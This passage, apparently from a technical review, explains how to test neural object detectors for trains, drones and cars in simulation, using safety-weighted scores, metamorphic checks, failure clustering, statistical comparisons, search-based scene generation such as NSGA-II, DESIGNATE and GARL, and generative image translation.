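A miss matters much more if the person is on the track than if they are behind a fence. Suppose a test includes 10 people on the track and 40 behind a fence. One detector misses five people behind the fence, and another misses five on the track, so both have a recall of 90 per cent. If each person on the track has a weight of 1 and each person behind the fence has a weight of 0.05, the first detector finds 98 per cent of the total weight and the second finds 58 per cent.

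Several published scores work this way. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) calculates the weight from an object's distance, whether its path leads to a collision, and the time left until then. *EPSM* (2025) also includes how severe the collision would be. In the tests of *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), missed objects lowered the score more when the scene involved high speeds. One distant object that hardly any detector found was irrelevant to safety. Treating distance this way would be wrong for a train, because its detector has to find the person 551 metres away.

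The weights are a matter of judgement, and a weighted average can still hide a single fatal miss. A stricter oracle for trains counts any missed person in the danger zone as a failure, however well the detector scores otherwise. The zone is the space the train needs to pass plus, for people, a strip on either side where the rush of air is dangerous. The strip gets wider as the train's speed increases. A simulator can automatically check whether the detector missed anyone in the zone.

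A moving train also gets many chances to detect the same obstacle. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* therefore proposes scoring a system on how far away it detects obstacles instead of whether it detects them. The score consists of the distance at which the system has detected a chosen percentage of obstacles and the number of false alarms per hour. The paper cites a German project that allowed at most one unnecessary emergency stop in 10,000 hours, which is one in 360 million images at 10 images per second. No detector judges single images that reliably, so a system has to combine several images before it brakes, and the oracle should judge the combined result.

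A test of driving software for cars shows that a detector can fail by detecting an object only intermittently. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran Baidu's Apollo in a simulator and measured the share of frames in which it detected each object. They matched Apollo's objects to the true ones by minimising the total distance between them instead of using IoU. With camera and laser scanner combined, the median share was 0.8 for vehicles but only 0.3 for pedestrians. Before one collision, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45 per cent of frames for four seconds. Detection became steady half a second before the impact, which was too late. Of 1,200 simulated rounds, 11 ended badly, eight of them in collisions, so most detection errors had no serious consequence.

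When a drone has to land, testers can judge the outcome directly. *Visual-based Safe Landing for UAVs in Populated Areas* (2022) counts the virtual landings in which the drone hits nobody and records how often someone is within 1 or 1.5 metres of the landing point. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) ranks landing on a busy road as more severe than hitting a person, because it can cause an accident with several deaths.

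False alarms can also be dangerous for a drone. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) points out that rejecting a valid landing zone can severely reduce safety, since there may be no other. How much a false alarm matters depends on how the drone uses its detections. In *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (2025), de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues give every pixel a risk value, from 0 for grass to 4 for people and vehicles, and the drone keeps the highest value it has assigned to each spot. If it detects a person in one frame and misses them in a later one, the spot stays blocked. But a single false alarm also blocks a good landing site for the rest of the descent.

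### Checking consistency without labels

Photographs and scenes rebuilt from them often have no true boxes. Engineers can still use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output changes as it should when the input changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserts an extra object into a photograph, which should not affect the detection of the objects already there. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) explains that the method also suits underwater robots, for which labelled images are scarce.

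The rule needs some tolerance. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) found that requiring identical detections produces many false reports, because boxes drift slightly from one image to the next. If the camera moves, the rule also has to allow for that movement. When a drone with a focal length of 4,000 pixels moves half a metre sideways at a height of 50 metres, everything on the ground shifts by 40 pixels. This is the full width of a person seen from above, so a person's old and new boxes would not overlap even if both were perfect.

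Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, used changes of viewpoint to test vision software for drones and underwater vehicles. Their tool, N2R-Tester, starts with a video of a real place or object. A program works out where the camera was for each image, and a neural network learns the scene as a neural radiance field (NeRF). For any point in space and viewing direction, a NeRF gives a colour c and a density σ. To render a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours along it:

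pixel colour = ∫ T(t)·σ(t)·c(t) dt, with T(t) = exp(−∫σ ds)

T is the share of light that gets through from the point at distance t, and it follows the same exponential law as light in fog. Because the network has learned the whole scene, the software can render it from positions where the camera never was.

The group built ten scenes, five of underwater walls and five of vehicles such as a bulldozer, a lorry and a bicycle. Each scene required 300 to 530 images and about an hour and a half of training on two graphics cards. The tool then rendered 2.4 images per second at 960 by 540 pixels. For every original camera position, it rendered six shifted views. Some shifts were slight, either sideways or up, some were larger, and some also tilted the camera. The camera always turned back towards the object to keep it in view, so the output should have stayed the same. The group counted an inconsistency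 when a measure of the output changed by more than 10, 20 or 50 per cent.

They tested four programs that find landmarks for underwater navigation and four image classifiers that a drone might carry. After one large upward shift, the classifier MobileNet labelled a vehicle as a trash can with a confidence of 0.53. For comparison, they also altered the original photographs by changing the brightness or covering parts with noisy or black patches. The shifted views had a limited advantage over these simple filters, producing a higher median number of inconsistencies on two of the five measures, and on a third only at the strictest threshold.

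The results are only indirect evidence about object detectors on drones. The classifiers assign one class to the whole image and draw no boxes, and the "drone" footage came from a handheld camera that circled the vehicles. The reconstruction can also cause errors, because a NeRF produces blurred patches or false walls where the video showed too little of the scene. Weihl and colleagues checked for this by rendering the original views and comparing the software's output on the real and rendered images. Measures of image quality were statistically related to the consistency of the output in 38 of 48 combinations. A shifted view lies further from the filmed path, so some inconsistencies may come from poorer image quality.

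No consistency check can catch an error that the detector repeats in every output being compared. A detector that misses a person from every angle, for example, passes. When two outputs are inconsistent, the check also does not show which one is wrong. If the simulator supplies the true boxes, engineers can compare each output with them.

### From failing images to failure points

The simplest way to find a failure point is to group the results by scene parameter and calculate the AP or the miss rate for each group. But grouping by one parameter at a time can be misleading. In the following invented example, each combination of fog and distance has 100 scenes, each with one person.

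| | Missed at 50 m | Missed at 200 m | Both distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 2 | 4 | 3% |
| Fog | 5 | 29 | 17% |

The overall miss rate is 10 per cent. The full table shows that the detector fails when fog and long distance are combined, although the results grouped by weather alone suggest that it is unsafe in fog at any distance. If a miss rate of 5 per cent is acceptable, the train can still run in fog at 30 kilometres per hour, because at that speed it can stop within 50 metres.

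Grouping only works for conditions that someone has recorded as parameters. If the detector misses people in front of a certain kind of hedge, but nobody recorded the kind of hedge, grouping won't reveal the pattern. Clustering the failing images can help. A neural network turns each failing image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and an algorithm sorts the lists into groups. Attaoui, Fahmy and Pastore (2023) compared 99 ways of doing this in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*. With the best one, almost every group contained images with a single cause of failure, even when that cause was rare among the failing images.

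An engineer still has to look at the groups and name the cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) gives examples from networks that work out where a person is looking. One group contained faces with a hidden eye, and others showed head positions missing from the training data. Another consisted of unlikely face positions that arose because the engineers could not fully control the simulator, so the fault was in the test rather than the network.

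For object detectors, clustering whole images often fails because a distant person fills so little of the picture that the images are grouped by background. *VISLIX* (2025) notes that most of these methods were made for classifiers, whereas detection depends on the object and its immediate surroundings. Engineers can instead cluster small sections cut out around each missed object. They also have to compare failures with successes. If 80 per cent of missed people stand near trees, that doesn't suggest trees cause the misses when 80 per cent of detected people stand near trees too. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds in such a check by generating possible explanations for a detector's failures and testing them statistically.

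### Finding the features that failures share

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing the suspected feature to see whether the failure follows. The method, SeFaR, starts with a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, do not accelerate", and 100 images on which the network meets it. An expert lists features that should make no difference, arranged from general to specific, for example the vehicle ahead, then its colour, then blue. An image-editing model changes one feature at a time, ten times per image, which gives 1,000 test images per feature.

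When the network fails on an edited image, a second model compares the image with the original and describes the differences in words. A program then groups descriptions that mean the same, such as "blue" and "dark blue". The most common groups become the features for the next round. In this way, SeFaR found that a driving network also failed when the car ahead was teal, a colour not on the expert's list.

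The same network broke the rule about accelerating in 39.7 per cent of the tests with a green vehicle, 11.3 per cent with a blue one and 10.5 per cent with a truck. A green truck led to failure in 25.5 per cent of tests, less often than a green vehicle in general, so the effects of two harmful features do not always add up. They did for a rule about steering, where changing the lighting caused 29.1 per cent of tests to fail, changing the traffic-light pole 26.7 per cent, and changing both 51.3 per cent.

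Only one of the three case studies used an object detector, a YOLOv8 model on an experimental NASA rover that has to recognise traffic cones and pedestrians. In that study, broad changes to the background caused more failures than changes to single details. The method depends on the editing model changing only what it was asked to change. According to automatic checks, 93.4 per cent of the edited images still met the condition in the requirement, for example that a pedestrian was in the rover's path. If an edit removes the pedestrian, the detector correctly reports nobody, but the oracle wrongly records a failure.

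### Comparing two conditions

Suppose a detector misses the person in 30 of 200 foggy scenes and in 12 of 200 clear ones. The miss rates are 15 and 6 per cent, a difference of 9 percentage points. With other scenes, the numbers would have come out slightly differently. The standard error measures this variation:

√(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.030

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from about 3 to 15 percentage points. Fog very probably makes the detector worse, but the effect could be small or large. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many scenes.

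Whether fog is a failure point depends on the acceptable miss rate. If that rate is 5 per cent, fog is a failure point, because the interval for the foggy scenes, 10 to 20 per cent, lies above it. The interval for the clear scenes runs from about 3 to 9 per cent, so the test does not show whether the detector is good enough in clear air.

A simulator can render the same 200 scenes with and without fog, which gives a more precise answer. Say the detector misses the person in both versions of 10 scenes, only in fog in 20, and only in clear air in 2. The totals are still 30 and 12, but the 10 scenes missed in both versions are difficult with or without fog, so they no longer obscure its effect. The interval for the difference narrows to between 4.6 and 13.4 points. If fog made no difference, each of the 22 scenes with a changed result would be equally likely to be missed only in fog or only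 in clear air. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would then occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests, compared with about once in 300 for the result from separate scenes.

These calculations also require independent scenes, but SeFaR's 1,000 tests per feature are edits of only 100 images. On photographs from Mars, added dust storms made a network miss large rocks in 2.4 per cent of tests. These roughly 24 failures could come from as few as three original images.

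### Testing many conditions at once

A tester who compares 20 harmless conditions with clear noon, accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false finding each time, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one if the comparisons are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted risk by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25 per cent for each. The fog result from separate scenes, with a probability of about 0.33 per cent, would narrowly miss that threshold and not count as established, while the result from paired scenes would pass easily.

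The condition with the most misses also tends to look worse than it is. If a detector misses 6 per cent of people in each of 40 conditions, and each condition has 50 scenes, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one condition shows seven or more misses, a rate of 14 per cent or higher, through bad luck alone. Clustering carries the same risk, because engineers look at the failures first and define the condition afterwards. Engineers should therefore render new scenes for each suspected failure point and judge it only by those.

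### When the detector never fails

A detector can pass every test scene in a condition and still be unsafe there. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of passing n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the rule of three: after n scenes without a failure, the miss rate may still be as high as about 3/n. That is 1.5 per cent for 200 scenes and 10 per cent for 30. In a minimal combinatorial test, each pair of conditions gets only one scene, for which the exact formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent.

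Railway safety targets are far too strict to verify by such counting. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) assume that the obstacle detection of a driverless freight train may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. They propose combining several detection channels, for example one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and treating an obstacle as present if any channel reports it. If two channels each miss one obstacle in a thousand and their misses are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million.

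The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the two channels fail independently, because fog or darkness can make both fail at once. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore require a statistical test of independence, and virtual scenes are well suited to supplying the data. If each channel fails in 30 of the same 200 foggy scenes, independent channels would both fail in about four or five. If both fail in 25, the second channel adds little protection in fog.

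## Searching for the scenes in which detection fails

A good detector works in most of the scenes an engineer can build, so most tests find no failure if the scenes are chosen without using earlier results. In search-based testing, an optimisation algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next scenes. For example, if the detector identified a person with lower confidence in light fog than in clear air, the next scenes can contain thicker fog.

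### Why random scenes and full grids waste simulation time

Suppose a detector fails only in a region that fills 0.1 per cent of the space of scenes. A tester who draws scenes at random hits this region once in 1,000 scenes on average. The chance that 1,000 scenes all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and the tester needs about 3,000 scenes for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. *In-Simulation Testing of Deep Learning Vision Models in Autonomous Robotic Manipulators* (Humeniuk and Reid, 2024) reports that one simulated test of a robot arm that picks up boxes took about 280 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 tests take more than three days and 3,000 take nearly ten.

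A full grid can be worse, because it can need a very large number of scenes to find a single failure region. Suppose detection fails in a region that covers a tenth of the range of each of three parameters (distance, fog density and sun angle), and no other parameter matters. The region fills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of the space. To be sure of hitting it, a grid needs ten values for each of these parameters, and because the tester does not know which parameters matter, every parameter gets ten. That makes 10,000 scenes with four parameters and 10 billion with ten. One in a thousand of these scenes would fail, all for the same reason.

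A search can find failures more efficiently than random draws if near-failures surround them. For example, if the detector's confidence falls gradually as the fog thickens, an algorithm can follow the decline until the detector misses the person. A search has no decline to follow, and does no better than random draws, when the detector fails for one shade of jacket but works perfectly for the neighbouring shades.

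### The parts of a genetic algorithm

Most of these searches use a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. It represents each scene as a list of numbers and starts with a set of random scenes. It then repeatedly combines and alters the scenes in which the detector did worst.

Humeniuk and Reid applied such a search to a real object detector, a version of YOLOv8 that draws rotated boxes. It gives a robot arm the position and orientation of three cardboard boxes on a conveyor belt. A scene consists of ten numbers: two coordinates and an angle for each box, and the brightness of the light. The boxes must not overlap and must lie within the camera's view.

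The algorithm ranks the scenes by a fitness value. This value should record more than success or failure, because a good detector succeeds in nearly all the first scenes, and those would all rank the same. Humeniuk and Reid added the detector's largest position error to its largest angle error, counting one centimetre as much as one degree. To test a person detector, one could use the confidence of the box that matches the person, with the threshold lowered to keep weak boxes. IoU alone is less useful because it is 0 for every complete miss, so all complete misses would rank the same.

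The program then selects parents, favouring the scenes with the largest errors. Crossover cuts the lists of two parents at a random point and swaps the ends to produce two new scenes. Mutation changes some values by 10 per cent or moves one box to a new random place. The program removes near-duplicates, simulates the new scenes and repeats the cycle. Each run had a population of 40 scenes and a limit of 220 tests.

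Over five runs with a suction gripper, the arm failed in 794 of 1,082 tests chosen by the search and in 532 of 1,093 random ones. With a two-fingered gripper, it failed in 34 of 1,084 chosen tests and 27 of 1,100 random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The search therefore helped least where failures were rare, which is where testers need it most. At such a low failure rate, a first population of 40 tests contains only one failure on average.

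The fitness value also measured the wrong thing for the second gripper. In 22 of the 34 failures, the detector had located the boxes accurately and the arm failed for another reason, such as too little room for the fingers. The search did find more detector errors. In 112 tests, up from 33, the detector was off by more than a centimetre or 5 degrees but the arm still succeeded.

### NSGA-II: severe failures that differ from one another

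A search that looks only for the worst scene tends to produce many versions of the same failure, so testers add diversity as a second goal. The two goals can conflict, since the scene most unlike the others may be one in which the detector works well. The usual algorithm for balancing them is NSGA-II, the second version of the "non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm". It checks whether one scene dominates another, meaning that the first is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Testers therefore don't need a formula for weighing diversity against severity.

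The following invented example shows one generation. A person stands on a railway track 50 to 550 metres from the camera, in fog with a visibility of 500 to 2,500 metres. The sun is 0 to 50 degrees above the horizon, and the person's clothing has a brightness of 0 to 100 per cent. The program measures severity by the detector's confidence that there is a person. Lower confidence is more severe, and anything below 0.5 is a miss. To measure diversity, the program divides the difference between two scenes in each parameter by that parameter's range, then adds up the four results. Each scene's diversity score is its difference from the most similar other scene.

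| Scene | Distance | Visibility | Sun | Clothing | Confidence | Difference | Rank | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450 m | 900 m | 40° | 70% | 0.55 | 0.4 | 2 | no |
| B | 250 m | 700 m | 5° | 20% | 0.60 | 0.5 | 2 | yes |
| C | 150 m | 2,100 m | 30° | 50% | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1 | yes |
| D | 350 m | 1,700 m | 10° | 90% | 0.75 | 0.2 | lower | no |
| E | 450 m | 900 m | 5° | 20% | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
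| F | 250 m | 700 m | 40° | 70% | 0.70 | 0.3 | lower | no |
| G | 450 m | 1,700 m | 10° | 90% | 0.65 | 0.2 | lower | no |
| H | 350 m | 500 m | 40° | 70% | 0.45 | 0.3 | 2 | yes |

The search starts with four random scenes, A to D. To choose a parent, NSGA-II draws two scenes at random and takes the better one. Suppose this pairs A with B, and then A with D. Crossover cuts A and B after the second parameter. Scene E gets the distance and fog of A and the sun and clothing of B, while F gets the reverse. Crossover then cuts A and D after the first parameter to produce G and H. Mutation lowers the visibility in H from 900 to 500 metres. The simulator renders the four new scenes, and the detector misses the person in E and H.

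NSGA-II now sorts all eight scenes. No scene dominates E, which has the lowest confidence, or C, which is least like the others, so these two have rank 1. With them set aside, no remaining scene dominates A, B or H, which have rank 2. The population holds four scenes, so only two of these three can stay. Within a rank, NSGA-II selects scenes whose scores lie far from those of the others, and it always keeps the extremes. It therefore keeps H, which has the lowest confidence of the three, and B, which has the largest difference. The next generation starts from B, C, E and H.

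Scene C stays in the population even though the detector finds the person easily. Keeping it uses some test runs, but it prevents the population from gathering around E.

Many searches also save their best finds in an archive, because a scene that drops out of the population would otherwise be lost. A common rule is to add a scene only if it differs enough from every scene already there. E and H differ by 1.6, so both would probably enter. A later scene that differed from E by only 0.2 would replace E if the detector did worse on the new scene. Otherwise, the program would discard the new scene.

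### DESIGNATE: searching with translated images

DESIGNATE, the method in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024), combines NSGA-II and an archive with image enhancement. It searches over simulator parameters, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator, turns the simulator's map of object classes into an image that looks like a photograph. The network under test receives this image instead of the simulator's own picture. The map still serves as ground truth, as long as the GAN draws every object where the map has it.

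Both networks in the study do segmentation rather than detection. One labels images of city streets for a car, and the other labels rocks, sand, bedrock and soil for a Mars rover. In the city, the search varied only the position and direction of the camera car. It measured severity by the pixel-level IoU for cars in the city and by the mean IoU over all classes on Mars. To measure diversity, the program used another network to turn each image into a list of numbers, then compared that list with the most similar one in the archive. Comparing pixels would be misleading, because a slight turn of the camera shifts almost all of them.

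Attaoui and colleagues did ten runs, each taking 12 scenes through 100 generations. They compared DESIGNATE with random scenes, with reduced versions of itself and with two earlier methods, TACTIC and DeepJanus. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs, and DeepJanus looks for pairs of nearly identical scenes where the network fails on only one. The table gives the tested network's median score, so a lower score means the method found harder images.

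| Method | City, IoU for cars | Mars, mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE, severity as the only goal | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| DESIGNATE without image translation | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DeepJanus with image translation | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | not tested |
| Random scenes with image translation | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The median does not show the most serious failures. In a quarter of DESIGNATE's city images, the network did not label a single car pixel correctly. When severity was its only goal, the search found city images that were even harder for the network but more alike.

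The comparison with random scenes somewhat favours the search. DESIGNATE's figures cover only its archive, which keeps only the harder of any two similar images and holds an average of 721 city images out of 1,200, while the random baseline includes nearly all of its images.

DeepJanus did slightly better than DESIGNATE in the city, mostly with distant cars that fill only a few pixels. Attaoui and colleagues consider these scenes irrelevant, since a distant car hardly affects what the car carrying the camera should do next. Such scenes would be among the most important on a railway, where a fast train has to detect a person more than a kilometre away.

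A tester could use the same search on an object detector by replacing the pixel score with the detector's confidence. The search might work less well, because a pixel score falls gradually as the network misses more of a car, whereas a detector's confidence can drop suddenly.

### ORBIT: searching without ground truth

Some simulators produce good images but no labels for the task. PANGU, a widely used simulator of planets and asteroids, does not mark which pixels show rock. Attaoui and Pastore (2025) therefore developed ORBIT, a successor to DESIGNATE, in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*. ORBIT keeps NSGA-II, the archive and the diversity goal, but measures severity by one of four signs that the network may be wrong. They tried all four on the Mars segmentation network, in a simulator that provides labels, so they could score the results afterwards.

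| Severity measure | How it works | Median of mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | compares the outputs for an image and its mirror image | 0.44 |
| Noise | compares the outputs with and without added noise | 0.48 |
| Surprise | measures how unlike the training images the network's internal activity is | 0.50 |
| Dropout | switches off random parts of the network in five runs and measures how much the output varies | 0.63 |
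| Ground truth (DESIGNATE) | compares the output with the correct labels | 0.50 |
| None (random scenes) | | 0.64 |

Three of the four measures found images about as hard as those found with ground truth, and dropout was hardly better than random. Attaoui and Pastore suggest a reason why the mirror test worked. If the outputs for an image and its mirror image disagree, at least one must be wrong, whereas output that varies under dropout can still be correct. Before the test, they had to train the network further on mirrored images so that mirroring alone would not cause errors.

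ORBIT's images were also much more varied than the random ones. The median distance to the most similar image was about 13, compared with 6 for random scenes. But the archive accepts a new image only if this distance is at least 12, so this rule explains most of the difference.

Like any consistency check, the mirror test misses errors that occur in both versions of an image. Engineers also still have to label the images by hand to know which are failures. When the simulator supplies correct labels, those labels are a better way to find failures. ORBIT is more useful for scenes from recordings or image generators.

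### A drone that lands on a marker

In DESIGNATE and ORBIT, each test is a single image. In *GARL*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched for failures during whole landings, in which a drone has to find a printed marker and land on it while people, dogs and birds move around. A genetic algorithm cannot easily plan these movements in advance, because they should depend on what the drone does. The group therefore used NSGA-II only to choose the weather, the sun's position, the marker's position, and the type, starting point and speed of each moving object. Its three goals are a landing far from the marker, a long landing time and diversity. During the flight, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) steers the moving objects every half second. In training, it earned rewards when the objects covered part of the marker or hit the drone.

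The tests took place in AirSim, on copies of two real sites, a basketball court and a lawn. A landing counted as a violation if the drone hit something or came down more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the marker. On the court, a conventional marker-reading program led to violations in 71.5 per cent of tests. A neural detector reduced this to 31.0 per cent, and adding a path planner that avoids obstacles reduced it to 20.6 per cent. The group then compared search methods on this last system, with 400 tests per method at each site and three repetitions.

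| Method | Violations, court | Violations, lawn | Tests until the tenth violation, court | Tests until the tenth violation, lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARL | 20.6% | 17.1% | 42 | 76 |
| Genetic algorithm alone | 14.3% | 9.2% | 73 | 113 |
| Random scenes with trained moving objects | 14.2% | 13.5% | 67 | 108 |
| Random scenes and movements | 9.4% | 8.5% | 205 | 112 |

GARL roughly doubled the violation rate of random testing. The paper reports an improvement of up to 18.35 per cent, but this is the gap in percentage points between GARL and the weakest method, which caused violations in only 2.25 per cent of tests on the court. On the lawn, the genetic algorithm alone was barely better than random scenes. Most violations there were collisions, which depend on how objects move during the landing.

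Liang and colleagues sorted the violations into five types and checked four of them with a real drone. Two were detection errors, and both also occurred over a sunny lakeside lawn. The detector lost the marker when a branch covered part of it, and it mistook a person in a black hooded top for the marker. The other two checks concerned the path planner. A ball moving through the depth camera's view did not change the recorded depth, and a chair pushed quickly under the drone made the planner stop with the same error message as in the simulator. They did not try to reproduce collisions with fixed objects such as branches, because it was too dangerous.

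These checks confirm that the kinds of failure are real, but they do not reproduce particular scenes. In one virtual scene, for example, the detector lost the marker when it was in fog and partly covered by a white object. The real flights also revealed problems that the simulator lacked, including small stains on the lens, blurred images and strong glare.

### Search compared with combinatorial testing

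A tester can also cover every pair or triple of parameter values once instead of searching. In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the approaches on two prototypes of an emergency braking system for cars. All methods used the same parameters and constraints, taken from European crash-avoidance tests with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The genetic algorithm minimized only the time to collision. The group ran the genetic algorithm and the random tests ten times each, with about 1,000 tests per run.

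| Method | Tests | Crashes, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | about 1,000 per run | 19.9% | 42.1% |
| Random | 978 per run | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Every pair | 978 | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Every triple | 21,418 | 8.6% | 8.9% |

The search caused by far the most crashes per test, but it missed some kinds of crash. The group distinguished five kinds, such as driving into the vehicle ahead or hitting the second pedestrian head-on. In more than 9,000 tests of system 2, the search never produced a head-on collision with the second pedestrian. The 978 tests that cover every pair produced one such collision, and the tests that cover every triple produced 286. The search had found easier crashes early and kept returning to them. The number of crashes it caused on system 2 also varied widely, from 109 to 661 per run.

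Klück and colleagues conclude that the methods complement each other. They suggest using search to find faults quickly during development and combinatorial testing for the final assessment. Adding a diversity goal to their search algorithm, which had none, might have reduced its blind spot. A tester could also use a set of scenes that covers every pair as the first population, so that the search starts from all parts of the space.

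### Simulator flaws, implausible scenes and misleading counts

A search moves towards any scene with a bad score, even if a flaw in the simulator caused it. DESIGNATE's results on Mars may be an example. The search found much harder images without image translation than with it, and Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to their crude Mars simulator, whose pictures confuse the network in ways that real ones would not. The translated images may also have been too easy, because the generator had learned from the same photographs as the tested network.

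Testers can reduce this risk by repeating each failure in a second simulator. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into the search. It first runs a sample of traffic scenes in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one, and trains a classifier to predict which scenes give the same result, pass or failure, in both. The search then uses the fast simulator for scenes where the classifier predicts the same result and the detailed one for the rest. In tests of two automated driving systems, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the detailed simulator as a search that used only the detailed simulator. Confirmation in a simulator is still weaker evidence than confirmation in a real drive. The method is also hard to transfer to object detectors, because the fast simulators save time by skipping perception and giving the driving system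 the true positions of objects.

A simulator can render an implausible scene perfectly, so a search also needs constraints. Sorokin and Friedl (2026), in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, generate views of car interiors and exclude scenes in which, for instance, a suitcase and a child occupy the same seat. Their search still produced failures at up to ten times the rate of random scenes. Liang and colleagues limited rain, fog and snow to 15 per cent of the simulator's maximum.

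Constraints can also hide real failures. DESIGNATE discards a translated image if the network scores more than 0.1 lower on it than on the simulator's image, assuming that the generator has left out a car. If the translated image is correct but harder, the filter removes the kind of failure the test is meant to find. It is safer to derive the constraints from the operational design domain before the search and to check a sample of the discarded scenes.

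The scenes are unrealistic partly because of the objects available to build them, which constraints cannot change. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), all eight participants rated a search-based tool as effective at finding unknown failures, but there were concerns that real obstacles are seldom as regular as the cubes and cylinders in the tests.

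Like any test that favours difficult scenes, a search does not show how often the system will fail in operation. Braking system 2 crashed in 3.5 per cent of the random tests and 42.1 per cent of the search's tests, although the possible scenes were the same. The random tests do not give a crash rate for real traffic either, because they drew all values with roughly equal probability.

To estimate a rate, the tester has to treat the search's result as a suspected failure point and sample new scenes there. Suppose a search for missed people on a railway leads to the conditions around scene E: distances beyond 400 metres, visibility below 1,000 metres, a low sun and dark clothing. The tester renders 200 new random scenes with these conditions, and the detector misses the person in 120 of them, or 60 per cent. If the tester estimates from weather records and incident reports that 0.05 per cent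 of encounters happen in such conditions, then misses in these conditions make up 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003 of all encounters, or 3 in 10,000. Apart from the sim-to-real gap and the uncertainty of both estimates, the overall miss rate is at least this high, because there may be failure points that the search did not find.

If a search finds no failures, Klück and colleagues regard the result as undefined. The rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the miss rate, because it assumes independent scenes and a search bases each scene on earlier ones. A tester who wants such a limit has to run a separate random test.

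## Making rendered scenes look real with generative image models

Even a good simulator produces images that look rendered. Skin can resemble plastic, leaves repeat, and the light is often too clean, so a detector trained on photographs may miss a virtual person whom it would detect in reality. A generative model can make these images look more like photographs, and some models can also change a scene from clear noon to night or snow. The model should change only textures, light and weather and leave every object in place, because the simulator's bounding boxes mark where objects are in the original image. If the model paints over a person, the test wrongly counts a miss when the detector finds no one there.

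### Translation with a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a survey of 91 studies by Song, Ye and colleagues (2025), explains that training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. When a GAN is used to make a virtual scene look real, its generator takes the rendered image or, as in DESIGNATE, the simulator's map of object classes as input.

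The obvious way to train such a generator is with pairs of inputs and the photographs they should become, but renders usually have no matching photographs because their scenes are virtual. One solution is to train the generator to produce real photographs from their hand-drawn class maps, then give it the simulator's maps. Another is a cycle-consistent network such as CycleGAN, which learns from a collection of renders and an unrelated collection of photographs. One generator turns renders into photographs, a second turns them back, and training penalises any difference between the original and the returned image. This makes the network less likely to remove a person from the scene, but does not rule it out.

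### Redrawing with diffusion

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs, and the network learns to predict that noise from the result. To enhance a render, the software first compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers, z₀, and then mixes this grid with noise:

z_t = √ᾱ_t·z₀ + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the image and the noise each have a weight of 0.71. At ᾱ_t = 0.1, the image has a weight of 0.32 and the noise 0.95.

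The network then removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt such as "photograph of a railway line at dusk". At each step it predicts the noise, and solving the formula for z₀ gives an estimate of the clean image. The noise has destroyed the render's fine detail, so the network fills in detail typical of photographs. Finally, a decoder turns the grid back into an image.

A text prompt does not fix where objects appear, so engineers add a guide image, usually with ControlNet. *ContRail* (Alexandrescu, Petec and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to railway scenes. ControlNet freezes the original diffusion network and trains only a copy of part of it, which also receives the guide image. The copy's output passes through layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the guide has no effect and the model generates images as well as before. The guide's influence grows during training.

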